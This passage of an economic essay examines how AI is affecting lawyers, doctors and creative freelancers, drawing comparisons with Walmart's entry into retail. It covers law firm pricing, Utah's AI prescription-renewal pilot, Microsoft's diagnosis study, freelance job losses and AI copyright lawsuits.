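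If companies were moving a lot of work in-house, one might also expect them to employ a growing share of lawyers. Zhang and colleagues found that the share of privately employed lawyers working outside the legal services industry rose from 28.7 percent in 2019 to 29 percent in 2024. It had grown much faster in the 2010s. Legal departments might be using AI to do more with the same staff, or they may have moved little work in-house.

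In theory, AI could push companies either way. Zhang and colleagues' model gives the amount of a certain kind of work at which a company should start doing it in-house:

threshold = annual fixed cost of an in-house team / (outside price per hour − in-house cost per hour)

If in-house legal work has a fixed cost of $200,000 a year plus $150 an hour, and outside firms charge $400 an hour, a company breaks even on doing the work itself at 800 hours a year. If AI cuts the fixed cost to $150,000 and the in-house hourly cost to $100, the threshold drops to 500 hours, and more companies should do the work themselves. But if AI also lets outside firms cut their price to $250 an hour, the threshold rises to 1,000 hours, and fewer companies should do the work themselves than before AI.

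### Why top firms can raise their prices

The largest firms' revenue grew by 13 percent in 2025 with almost no increase in billable hours, so they earned about 13 percent more per hour. Roberts and Wilkins add that demand in late 2025 grew by less than 2 percent for the top 100 firms and by nearly 5 percent for midsize firms.

Competition from cheaper firms can lead an expensive one to raise its price. Suppose a firm's lawyers cost it $200 an hour. It can sell 60 hours of routine work to clients who will pay up to $500 an hour, and 40 hours of high-stakes work to clients who will pay up to $900. If it must charge everyone the same, it makes a profit of $30,000 at $500 an hour and $28,000 at $900, so it charges $500. Then AI improves the cheaper firms, and routine clients will now pay this firm at most $400. Keeping them would reduce its profit to $20,000, so it raises its price to $900 and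 loses them.

Zhang and colleagues develop a fuller version of this argument, in which clients can also forbid their lawyers to use AI on sensitive matters. They found that firms with lower revenue per lawyer had integrated AI more fully, which is consistent with AI strengthening the cheaper competitors. But the largest firms' hours stayed level, whereas the firm in the example loses 60 percent of its work. Clients were also already moving work to cheaper firms before generative AI existed. The higher rates could simply reflect strong demand for well-known lawyers.

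### Lawyers' jobs and small practices

The stable share of lawyers working in-house doesn't show whether the total number of lawyers is rising or falling. It also leaves out paralegals, who do much of the document work that AI products handle. The gap in young people's employment in the American payroll data covers professional, information and financial services together, so it doesn't establish what happened to junior legal staff either.

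Solo and small firms mostly serve individuals, so household spending on legal services is a rough measure of how they are doing. Zhang and colleagues report that this spending, adjusted for inflation, has stayed above its pre-pandemic trend. A widespread loss of clients to chatbots would probably have pushed it down. However, spending could also have stayed high because fewer clients paid higher fees, or because growth at larger firms offset losses at solo practices.

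AI tools could help small law practices most with non-legal work, such as finding clients, administration and chasing payment. Curl and colleagues cite a 2017 survey by Clio, a legal software company, in which lawyers collected payment for only 1.6 hours of an eight-hour day and spent much of the rest on these tasks. At the average rate of $260 an hour, they earned $416 a day. If software took over enough of the other work to double their paid hours, lawyers could halve their hourly rate and earn the same.

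### People who now get no help

Lower prices could bring in many new clients, because a lot of people with legal problems have no lawyer. Debt collection is the clearest case. US debt lawsuits grew from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013, and more than 70 percent of the people sued lose automatically because they never respond. Many of the claims have no merit, and responding isn't complicated. New York has a form with boxes to tick, but it uses the legal term "laches" for a defense based on the other side's delay in suing.

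A chatbot could explain that word in seconds, and so could a human volunteer. But when the nonprofit Upsolve trained volunteers to help with the form, it worried that they might be practicing law without a license and asked a federal court to protect them. The court ruled for Upsolve, but an appeals court overturned the decision.

The growth in self-represented federal cases shows that some people will use the courts more when legal work becomes easier, but they are not necessarily the people who most need help. Cohen-Sasson found that the increase didn't clearly match the poorest groups. One plaintiff interviewed in Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* is a software engineering manager at Google. The number of people defending federal cases without a lawyer fell slightly. Most people sued over debts are in state courts, which the studies don't cover.

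Self-represented plaintiffs whose complaints showed signs of AI won no more often than other self-represented plaintiffs, and judges dismissed more of their complaints (61.1 percent, compared with 53.6 percent). AI may have caused some of those dismissals by producing polished arguments for weak claims, or people with weak claims may be more likely to use AI. Either way, for someone who would not otherwise have sued, the fair comparison is with having no case at all.

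### When both sides do more legal work

Curl and colleagues argue that AI won't make legal results cheaper by default, even if it makes each document cheaper. They build on legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's point that the value of legal work is often relative, since a client in a lawsuit needs a better case than the other side's. If both sides can produce twice as much legal work for the same money, both may do so without either gaining an advantage.

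A simple model shows how the whole saving could disappear. Two companies are fighting over an amount V. Each document costs c, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of all the documents produced. A company that produces x documents while its opponent produces y expects to gain:

V × x / (x + y) − c × x

Each company keeps adding documents until the next one would cost as much as it adds to the company's expected winnings. This happens when V × y / (x + y)² = c, where V is the amount at stake, x is the number of documents the company produces, y is the number its opponent produces, and c is the cost per document. If the two companies are alike, each produces V / (4c) documents and spends V / 4. With $400,000 at stake and documents costing $1,000, each produces 100 and spends $100,000. If AI cuts the cost to $500, each produces 200, still spends $100,000, and still has a 50 percent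 chance of winning.

In this model, halving the price of legal work doubles the quantity, so the price elasticity of demand is one. The same response to cheaper groceries would give households twice as much food, but here the companies get twice as many documents, which are of no benefit unless the additional work helps the judge reach a better decision.

Curl and colleagues' main precedent is discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant documents. Computers made documents easier to search but also created far more of them, and lawyers could raise an opponent's costs by asking for too much or burying useful pages among useless ones. Average annual litigation costs at the largest American companies rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008, though Curl and colleagues accept that this before-and-after comparison can't prove digital documents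 caused the increase. Merger agreements also grew, from 35 pages in 1996 to 88 in 2016, but some of the new pages may protect clients against real risks.

There are early signs that AI is escalating litigation. A partner at the law firm Fisher Phillips told Strom that defending an employment case against someone without a lawyer can cost 10 to 15 percent more than usual, because these plaintiffs file more motions and demand larger settlements. Shah and Levy found that entries in the court record during the first 180 days of self-represented cases had risen by 158 percent by mid-2025. The number of such cases rose by about 79 percent, so entries per case must have risen by very roughly 40 percent. This means more work for defendants and judges, and only Congress can add permanent federal judgeships.

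The argument applies much less to work without an opponent, such as writing a will. Negotiating a contract falls in between, because good lawyers can find terms that leave both sides better off. Even in lawsuits, courts can limit how many pages each side files. So cheaper legal work is most likely to save clients money on wills, simple property sales and routine paperwork, and least likely to do so in large lawsuits.

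### The closest retail pattern

The retail studies most consistently found displacement, which is hard to see in law so far. Cases with lawyers have fallen only slightly, household spending on legal services has held up, and the largest firms are earning more. The retail evidence also suggested that practices whose work most resembles what AI can do would lose the most, but Zhang and colleagues found no consistent sign that legal specialties in which AI performs better lost work faster after 2022. Billable hours in patent and tax law were falling, but the decline began before generative AI became widely available.

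Top law firms most closely resemble the large supermarket chains, which barely cut their prices when a Supercenter opened and may have lost their most price-conscious customers to it. Top firms have raised their rates, while cheaper firms have gained work faster. Unlike supermarkets near a new Supercenter, however, top firms have not lost sales.

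## Medical care

Large retailers have already entered medicine. Pharmacies, supermarkets and chains such as Target and Walmart opened small clinics in their shops to give vaccinations and treat minor illnesses such as sinus and urinary infections. A nurse practitioner is often the only person on duty. Nonprofit Quarterly reported more than 2,000 of these clinics with 6 million visits a year, or about eight a day at each clinic.

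### Clinics inside shops

Whether a clinic takes patients from doctors depends on what those patients would otherwise have done. Someone with a sore throat might have gone to a family doctor or an emergency room, or stayed at home. Ashwood, Gaynor and colleagues (2016) studied this choice for 11 minor conditions, using claims to the insurer Aetna from 2010 to 2012. HealthLeaders reports that they compared 519,542 people in 22 cities who had used a clinic with a random sample of 861,557 who had not.

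An estimated 58 percent of clinic visits were new, meaning that the patient would not otherwise have sought care. Of the visits that replaced other care, 93.1 percent replaced a trip to a doctor's office and 6.9 percent a trip to an emergency room, according to AJMC. So out of every 100 clinic visits, about 39 replaced a trip to a doctor's office and about 3 a trip to an emergency room.

Clinics charged less per visit, yet total spending rose. Harvard Medical School's *Lower Prices, Higher Spending* explains that new visits added $35 per person per year, while replaced visits saved $21. The net increase of $14 raised spending on these conditions by 21 percent. The share of new visits at which spending would have stayed the same is:

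break-even share = saving per replaced visit / (saving per replaced visit + cost per new visit)

By Ashwood and colleagues' figures, the clinics would have saved money if less than about 45 percent of their visits had been new use of care rather than replacements for visits elsewhere. The study's estimate of 58 percent could be too high if clinic users simply had more infections than non-users, a difference it did not fully adjust for.

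New visits can also prevent illness. *Check Up Before You Check Out* (Alexander, Currie and Schnell, 2019) used records of every emergency room visit in New Jersey from 2006 to 2014 to compare people living within two miles of a clinic with people two to five miles away, before and after clinics opened or closed. People near an open clinic were 4.1 to 12.3 percent less likely to use an emergency room for minor conditions and for preventable ones, such as influenza or complications of diabetes. Some people living two to five miles away also use the clinic, so the true effect is probably larger (Managed Healthcare Executive).

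Alexander and colleagues estimated that clinics throughout New Jersey would save over $70 million a year in emergency care, or roughly $8 per resident. That figure leaves out the cost of the additional clinic visits. Ashwood and colleagues counted those visits but looked only at minor conditions, so they would have missed the savings when a diabetic avoided a crisis because a clinic had checked their blood sugar.

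The effect of retail clinics on emergency visits is also disputed. *Association Between the Opening of Retail Clinics and Low-Acuity Emergency Department Visits* (2017) covered 2,053 emergency departments in 23 states and measured the share of each department's surrounding area that was a short drive from a clinic. Nonprofit Quarterly reports that RAND, a research organization, found no reduction in emergency visits. An effect that is strongest within two miles could be hard to detect across a hospital's whole area.

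### Why Walmart closed its health centers

In 2019 Walmart began opening full health centers, with doctors, dentists, X-rays and laboratory tests. It had planned 75, but on April 30, 2024, it announced that it would close all 51 of its centers, in five states, along with its online medical service. Walmart (2024) said it had found no "sustainable business model". It blamed rising operating costs and a "challenging reimbursement environment" (quoted in Retail Dive), meaning the amounts that insurers and government programs paid.

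A shop whose costs rise can raise its prices, but a clinic often has to accept the payment an insurer offers. Suppose a clinic costs $1.2 million a year to run and insurers pay $100 a visit. It needs 12,000 visits to break even. If costs rise by 5 percent and the payment doesn't, it needs another 600 visits, which its staff may not have time for.

Walmart's advantages in retail also did little to lower a clinic's costs. Efficient warehouses reduce the price of groceries but not the cost of a doctor's time. Walmart kept its nearly 4,600 pharmacies and more than 3,000 vision centers, which sell goods as well as care.

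The company's explanation may be incomplete. Fortune (2024) reported that Walmart had held talks about selling the clinics, and that the order of the talks and the closure puzzled some people close to the events. But KFF Health News' *Walmart's Closure Of Clinics Is Part Of Larger Retail Retreat* reports that other retailers were leaving medicine too, so the problem was not unique to Walmart. An AI platform has a better chance of lowering the cost that Walmart could not, because its product can do some of the clinician's work.

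### AI for patients and for hospitals

AI companies already offer health advice directly to the public. Microsoft has a consumer service called Copilot Health, and Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* says the company expects to improve it with a model it is building with the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. In July 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices and drugs in the US, said it had not authorized any AI chatbot. People can still ask a chatbot about their symptoms, but it can't order a blood test or prescribe a drug unless a government makes an exception.

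Sales to health services are much larger. *NHS rolls out Microsoft Copilot to 505,000 clinicians* (Shroff, 2026) describes a rollout across Britain's public health service. Smaller vendors sell software for particular chores. In *AI takes on more of the paperwork at the doctor's office* (Friesen, 2026), MEDFAR says its product can work out which patient an incoming fax concerns and file it in the right chart. These tools leave patients with the same doctor, so any jobs they eliminate would probably be clerical.

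In June 2026 ARPA-H, an American agency that funds health research, chose teams for a more ambitious project, a three-year program to build an AI agent that could care for heart patients around the clock. Shroff writes that one aim is to make the FDA define how such agents can get approval.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

The clearest case of AI doing a doctor's work is in Utah, where a start-up called Doctronic renews prescriptions. State law normally reserves this for licensed professionals, but Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive rules temporarily to test a new product. The office announced the Doctronic pilot in January 2026. It covers about 190 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, and a renewal costs $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

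A patient confirms their identity and answers questions about their medicines and medical history. The system looks up the existing prescription in a national pharmacy database and checks for side effects and drug interactions. It can then recommend a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or pass the request to a Doctronic doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances.

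The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out three phases for the pilot. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. In the second, doctors review renewals soon after the system issues them, and in the third they check only a random sample. The pilot was still in the first phase after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

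Fierce Healthcare also gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91 percent of them. When a second doctor looked at the rest, the share that at least one doctor approved rose to 97 percent. For 1,000 requests, these rates work out as follows:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal, first doctor agrees | 655 |
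| AI recommends renewal, only second doctor agrees | 43 |
| AI recommends renewal, neither doctor agrees | 22 |
| AI refers to a doctor, who thinks this was right | 193 |
| AI refers to a doctor, who thinks this was too cautious | 87 |

The 22 matter most for safety because most of them would go straight to a pharmacy in the final phase. They aren't necessarily dangerous, since a doctor may only have wanted more information. But the reviewers worked for Doctronic, and agreement between a doctor and the AI doesn't show that patients stayed well. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary of their article in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Jaiswal and colleagues add that no public information shows the system can see laboratory results. A doctor who reviews only what the AI collected could also miss a problem that those results would reveal.

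From January to September, the service received 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter. That is hard to reconcile with the 72 percent it recommended for renewal, unless many people abandoned their requests or "completed" has a narrower meaning. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the results for the state. In 13 of the renewals reviewed, there were safety concerns and both doctors disagreed with the AI.

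Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot in April. The state refused because doctors were still approving every renewal. Alan Smith, the board's chair, told the Associated Press that patients' circumstances have often changed after six months. He also said the list of drugs included blood thinners, which can be dangerous for someone who has developed a stomach ulcer. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that the state has since removed several drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

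Utah has allowed another company, Legion Health, to renew prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs. *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a third, Nolla Health, is moving into first prescriptions for acne. This would be a larger step than renewal because no doctor would already have chosen the drug.

### Microsoft's diagnosis test

Diagnosis is harder to automate than renewal, but in simulations AI now does it better than general doctors. On October 22, 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that starts with a short description of a patient, then asks questions and orders tests one at a time. Several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, challenge one another's proposals and weigh the cost of each test before the system gives a final answer.

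On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80 percent and physicians scored 47 percent, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Park (박, 2026), in *의사보다 낫네*, an article for the Korean news site iNews24, adds that there were 304 hard cases and that physicians without reference materials got 22 percent right.

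The emergency result is more relevant to ordinary care. The journal's cases are unusual by design, and hospitals would normally give them to specialists or a team. Park notes that the physicians in the test were generalists, so their 36 percent doesn't show how well a hospital would have done. Generalists do see typical emergency cases, and the system still led by 33 percentage points on those.

Simulated patients also answer the questions they are asked, whereas real patients forget symptoms, leave out embarrassing details or describe pain misleadingly. A doctor may also notice from across the room that someone is struggling to breathe. The doctor has to decide how urgently to treat the patient before the diagnosis is certain, and then see whether the treatment works. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did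 not establish what would happen to real patients.

Serious illness is also rarer in routine care than in a test made up of very hard cases. Suppose 1,000 people see a doctor about headaches and two have a dangerous disease. A system that finds both but also suspects the disease in 5 percent of the others would send about 50 people without it for scans. The test can't measure how often these false alarms occur, because every patient in it has something unusual to find. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients, which could show this.

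### When an insurer pays

Walmart won customers by charging less, but a lower price may matter little to a patient with insurance. Suppose a doctor's visit costs $120, of which the patient pays $20 and the insurer $100. A rival offers the same care for $60. An uninsured patient would save $60 by switching. An insured patient whose plan doesn't cover the rival would pay $40 more. If the plan covers the rival and the patient still pays $20, the insurer would save the whole $60, so it has the main reason to encourage the switch.

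Where the government pays for care, as in Britain, a platform's natural customer is the health service. In the US, a platform can persuade insurers to pay or charge patients so little that they don't need insurance to cover it. Doctronic's $4 fee is less than many insured patients pay for a visit.

At that price, total spending could fall even if most use were new. Each time a $4 renewal replaces a $120 visit, it saves $116, so spending would break even if 97 percent of use were new, compared with 45 percent for retail clinics. But nearly free advice can lead to more expensive care. If each new use also led to an average of $100 in tests and appointments, the break-even share would drop to 53 percent. A chatbot that refers worried people to doctors could raise spending, and everyone who pays insurance premiums would share the cost.

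### Who holds the license and who pays for mistakes

States license doctors and the FDA oversees devices, but an AI that prescribes fits neither system well. Perrone reports that Doctronic's executives see their product as part of medical practice, which states regulate, and would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The FDA has signaled that it will mostly not intervene. For now, entry depends on temporary state waivers. Utah's agreement with Doctronic was for 12 months, and the state can cancel it.

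More states may follow. Texas and Wyoming also waive rules for AI companies, and lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have proposed licensing AI medical services. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, which wrote the template for many of these bills, attributes most of the opposition to doctors' economic fears. Doctors have an interest in keeping work for themselves, but this doesn't refute Smith's point about blood thinners.

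Liability can limit entry even where the law permits it. If one renewal in 100,000 caused harm that cost $500,000 to compensate, the average cost would be $5 per renewal, more than the $4 fee. A company can make the business viable by causing less harm or by paying for less of it. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance, but Jaiswal and colleagues report that its terms of service cap damages, require individual arbitration and disclaim any doctor–patient relationship. The state's agreement preserves patients' legal remedies, so a court may have to decide how far to enforce those terms. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not settled the question because very few people have brought it before them.

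A platform that sells tools to a hospital faces less liability risk, because a doctor makes the decision and the hospital already has insurance. As in law, this favors selling to professionals. But if the hospital still needs a doctor to accept responsibility, buying the tool can't save it that doctor's whole salary.

### Two counties, with and without enough doctors

*Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (Axios, 2026) reports that supporters of the Utah pilot argue it will help most in rural areas with few physicians. The number of doctors also determines whether AI takes work from them. In a hypothetical example, patients in each of two counties want 10,000 routine visits a year, and each doctor can provide 2,500. One county has four doctors and the other has two. If an AI service handles 3,000 visits in each county without increasing demand, doctors in the first county lose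 3,000 visits. Doctors in the second lose none, because patients still want 7,000 visits and the two doctors can provide only 5,000.

| | Four doctors | Two doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' visits before AI | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Visits people wanted but could not get | 0 | 5,000 |
| Visits handled by AI | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Doctors' visits after AI | 7,000 | 5,000 |
| Visits people still cannot get | 0 | 2,000 |

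Doctors in the first county lose 30 percent of their routine visits, slightly more than one doctor's work. Doctors in the second county lose none, even if half of the AI's users would otherwise have seen a doctor, because other patients are waiting to take those appointments. These doctors would lose visits only if the AI handled more than 5,000.

If 58 percent of the AI visits were new, as at retail clinics, the first county's doctors would lose only 1,260 visits, or 12.6 percent. They would lose fewer still if the AI referred some patients back to them. But Doctronic refers patients to its own telehealth doctors, who may live anywhere, so a local practice could lose the complicated cases along with the simple ones.

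The second county could miss out on a new doctor, which is a less visible loss. Its 5,000 unmet visits were enough to support two more doctors before AI, but only 2,000 remain afterwards, too few to fill one doctor's schedule. If a doctor would have moved there, the AI service may have prevented it, much as a Supercenter can discourage someone from opening a shop. Residents would get routine care sooner but have nobody new to set a broken arm. Where no doctor was going to come anyway, the service is a clear gain, provided it is safe.

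### More care, and some lost visits

Most visits to the retail clinics were new, although about 39% replaced visits to doctors' offices. The clinics were therefore more like a low price that expands a market than a Supercenter that takes sales from its rivals.

AI in medicine has not yet measurably produced either pattern. Utah's 2,317 requests in nine months are too few to affect doctors' incomes in a state of about 3.5 million people, and nobody has reported what those patients would have done otherwise. Census data also showed no decline among young workers in the jobs more exposed to AI in health, education and public administration.

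AI prescription renewals might displace more work than retail clinics did, because everyone who asks for one has already seen a prescriber. Some patients would otherwise have let their prescriptions lapse, so the service adds care for them. The rest would have gone back to their doctor, who might have used the visit to check their blood pressure or offer a vaccination. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* warns that patients could lose this preventive care. The same kind of care seems to have kept people near New Jersey's retail clinics out of the emergency room.

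## Creative work

Creative work is easier for an AI company to enter than law or medicine. Designers, writers and illustrators need no license, so a chatbot can legally do their work for anyone. Unlike much legal advice, a logo is also something a buyer can judge at once. (Translation is an exception, because someone who pays for a Japanese version of a contract usually can't check it.)

Distance doesn't protect creative workers either. Supercenters hurt supermarkets only within about two miles, but copywriters in Dhaka and Ohio face the same chatbot. Once a company has trained a model, it can also produce another page or image very cheaply, whereas Walmart has to buy every item it sells.

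The best evidence comes from online marketplaces where clients hire freelancers for short jobs. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* points out that an employee's job bundles many tasks under a contract that is slow to change. Clients can stop hiring freelancers immediately, so AI's effects should appear sooner on these marketplaces and may be larger there than among employees.

### The first months after ChatGPT

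Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, studied about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork, one of the largest freelance marketplaces, from January 2022 to April 2023. Using difference-in-differences, they found that after ChatGPT appeared, writers and editors had 2 percent fewer monthly jobs and 5.2 percent lower earnings relative to freelancers in less affected occupations. Designers, image editors and artists had almost identical losses after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out in 2022.

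The true fall in jobs was probably much larger than 2 percent. The researchers transformed the job counts in a way that gives accurate percentages only when the counts are well above zero, and most freelancers start no job in a given month. They also estimate that the share of writers starting a job in a given month fell by about a tenth, and that those who did start one had 4.7 percent fewer jobs. Together, these estimates imply that the average number of jobs fell by about 14 percent (0.9 × 0.953 = 0.858).

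In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024) counted 1.2 million job posts that clients placed on a large, unnamed freelance marketplace from July 2021 to July 2023. In the eight months after ChatGPT's release, posts for writing fell by 30 percent relative to posts for data entry, audio and video work. After the image generators appeared, posts for graphic design fell by 18 percent and those for 3D modeling by 16 percent. As few as a quarter of posts led to a hire, so paid work may have fallen by more or less than the number of posts did. In the published version, Demirci and colleagues add that the shortage of posts increased competition among freelancers.

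### Larger losses by 2026

Those studies measured the effects of models that are now several generations old. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026 and ranked job categories by AI exposure, using scores from *GPTs are GPTs*. After ChatGPT's release, contracts in the most exposed category, translation, fell by 7 percent relative to unexposed categories. In the last four quarters, the gap was 9.6 percent.

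These percentages also understate the fall in contracts, because they measure the change in one plus the number of contracts. For a freelancer with one contract a quarter, a 7 percent fall in that total means 14 percent fewer contracts. The data leave out anyone who closed their account before March 2026. The exposure scores cover only language models, so photography scores 0.02 out of 1 even though image generators compete with photographers.

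Clients also kept posting fewer jobs. An analysis of 2.2 million Upwork posts found that writing posts fell by 32 percent and translation posts by 20 percent in 2025 compared with the year before, according to The Financial Express' *How artificial intelligence is dismantling the freelancer economy's lower rungs*. Posts for IT and networking fell by 27 percent, so some of the decline may have had nothing to do with creative work.

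*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) tracks firms' spending on freelance marketplaces and AI companies, using data from Ramp, an expense-management company that employs Stevens. Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, freelance marketplaces' share of firms' spending fell from 0.66 to 0.14 percent, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 percent. More than half of the firms that bought freelance work in the second quarter of 2022 bought none three years later. But the sample includes only firms that were buying freelance work in early 2022, and some of them would have finished their projects and stopped anyway.

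Stevens estimates that the heaviest users of freelancers spent 3 cents more on AI for every dollar they cut from freelance spending, and that the next-heaviest group spent 30 cents more. If AI did the same work, even 30 cents on the dollar would be a 70 percent price cut, far larger than Walmart's 10 percent. But spending records don't show whether AI did the same work, and they cover programmers as well as writers and designers.

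### Copy, pictures, voice and film

The losses depend heavily on the type of work. Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, sorted job posts into 116 skill groups and compared demand with its earlier trend. Demand for writing and translation fell by 20 to 50 percent, with the sharpest drop in jobs lasting one to three weeks. Complexity Science Hub's *How Is Generative AI Impacting the Freelance Job Market?* reports that job posts for writing "About Us" pages fell by half.

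| Type of work | Change in job posts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| "About Us" pages | −50% | Complexity Science Hub |
| Writing in general | −30% | Demirci and colleagues |
| Translation, Western languages | −30% | Complexity Science Hub |
| Translation, other languages | −20% | Complexity Science Hub |
| Graphic design | −18% | Demirci and colleagues |
| 3D modeling | −16% | Demirci and colleagues |
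| Voice and film | No estimate | |

All of these figures are from 2023 or earlier. They fit Upwork's own account, *AI Trends on the World's Work Marketplace*, which says AI is replacing the cheapest and most routine jobs. Translators did badly even though many clients can't judge a translation, so the difficulty of judging their work did not protect them.

Voice and film have no estimate because Demirci and colleagues included audio and video jobs in their comparison group. Their unadjusted averages suggest that posts for such work fell by only about 7 percent after ChatGPT's release, compared with almost 40 percent for writing. But the data end in July 2023, before good video generators were widely available. Siddiq and Zhang count audio and music production as unexposed up to 2026, so if AI has taken some of that work since July 2023, their estimate of losses in other categories is too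 low.

### Experienced freelancers

Hui and colleagues compared freelancers by past earnings, number of jobs, ratings and hourly rate, and found no sign on any measure that those with stronger records lost less. Those who had earned the most beforehand lost more, although many of the other differences could be due to chance.

Siddiq and Zhang found the same thing over a longer period. They split freelancers into halves by how much their profiles had helped them win work before ChatGPT, including their education, experience and client reviews. The half with stronger profiles still got more contracts afterwards, but their lead shrank by 6.2 percent more in the most exposed category than in unexposed ones, and by 10.3 percent more in the last four quarters. By then, clients in exposed categories were also moving towards cheaper freelancers.

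The likely reason is that AI improves weak writers' work more than strong writers' work, so clients see less reason to pay for the best. The clients who cared most about quality may also have left the marketplace. The freelance pattern differs from the payroll data, in which young employees lost ground and experienced ones did not. An experienced employee knows the employer's business, whereas a freelancer mostly sells a finished piece of work that a client can compare with a chatbot's.

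Freelancers can use AI too, but they may not benefit from the time it saves. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh. Most used AI, and most of those users expected it to shrink their market. When clients use the same tools, they base the price on the shorter working time. Suppose a brochure takes ten hours and sells for $200. If AI cuts the work to four hours and the client still pays $20 an hour, the price falls to $80, and the freelancer must sell two and a half times as many brochures to earn the same income.

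### An image marketplace that admitted AI

Freelance data show what workers lost but not what buyers gained. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) measures both on one of the largest marketplaces for stock images, the ready-made pictures that businesses and journalists license. In December 2022, the marketplace began letting artists sell AI-generated images if they labeled them. It excluded AI images from some subjects, mainly because of legal concerns about brand names, and the paper uses those subjects as its comparison group.

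*Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026) gives the latest estimates. The number of new images rose by 136 percent and total sales by 82 percent. Sales of images made without AI fell by 28 percent, and the number of active artists who didn't use AI by 29 percent. The table applies these and Goldberg's other estimates to a market that would have had 100 of each without the change. The AI column is the difference between the other two.

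| | Without AI | With AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active artists | 71 | 76 | 147 |
| New images | 85 | 151 | 236 |
| Sales | 72 | 110 | 182 |

Of the 110 sales of AI images, 28 (about a quarter) replaced sales of other images and 82 were additional. That share is uncertain because the 2025 version put the rise in total sales at only 39 percent. With the same loss of 28 sales, about 42 percent of AI sales would have replaced sales of other images.

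Artists who kept working without AI each sold about as many images as before, because sales of non-AI images and the number of artists making them fell by almost the same proportion. But each artist uploaded about 20 percent more images to make those sales. The other artists may have left the marketplace or started using AI. Goldberg's measure of quality rose slightly for images made without AI, which suggests that weaker artists were the most likely to leave or switch.

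Prices can't explain the growth in sales, because the marketplace charges the same for every image and did not change its prices. Buyers got more variety and better pictures. Because prices are fixed, artists without AI could not win customers back by charging less. They receive 33 percent of the net price of each license, so a 28 percent drop in sales would cut their combined royalties by about 28 percent.

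The comparison could exaggerate the losses if artists moved from subjects that allowed AI images to subjects that didn't. The losses also varied by subject. In the 2025 version, artists without AI fared better in pictures of people, where sellers need a signed release from anyone recognizable. In small niche markets, production switched almost entirely to AI. Labels may help some artists stay in business. Makridis (2026) argues in *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI* that reliable proof of origin becomes valuable if audiences prefer work made by people.

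### Competing with a product trained on your work

Walmart didn't need local grocers' help to compete with them, but AI companies train image generators on illustrators' and photographers' pictures, and chatbots on writers' books and articles. In many cases, nobody asked or paid the people who made this work.

Walmart pressed its suppliers to cut their costs, but it still paid for what they delivered, and they could refuse the next order. A novelist whose book is already in a training set can withhold only future books. Amazon's marketplace is a closer parallel, because Amazon seems to have used information about its sellers' products to decide which ones to sell itself.

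Whether AI companies have to pay depends in the US on fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, how much was copied and the effect on the original's market. So far the results have depended on the facts of each case:

- In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reports.
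- In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the same month, Meta won against 13 authors. The judge said they needed a decisive case on market harm, but the record contained no evidence of it (PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026)).
- In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, on September 29, 2026, a federal appeals court ruled against a start-up that had trained a legal search tool on summaries from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database.

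The Ross ruling is the most favorable to creators, because the start-up's product competed directly with the database it had copied from. The court called the use "minimally transformative at best", according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), written for the rightsholders' group Copyright Alliance, treats the ruling as a warning to companies such as OpenAI. But Ross's tool found passages in court opinions and did not write anything. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges stressed that the case did not involve generative AI.

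### The argument over market dilution

The next big test is a group of lawsuits against OpenAI in New York. The plaintiffs argue that AI harms authors through "market dilution", flooding the market with competing works even if none of them copies a particular book. The nonprofit Authors Alliance opposes this theory. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026) explains the nonprofit's worry that courts would not confine such a rule to AI, since human authors also learn from existing books and then compete with them.

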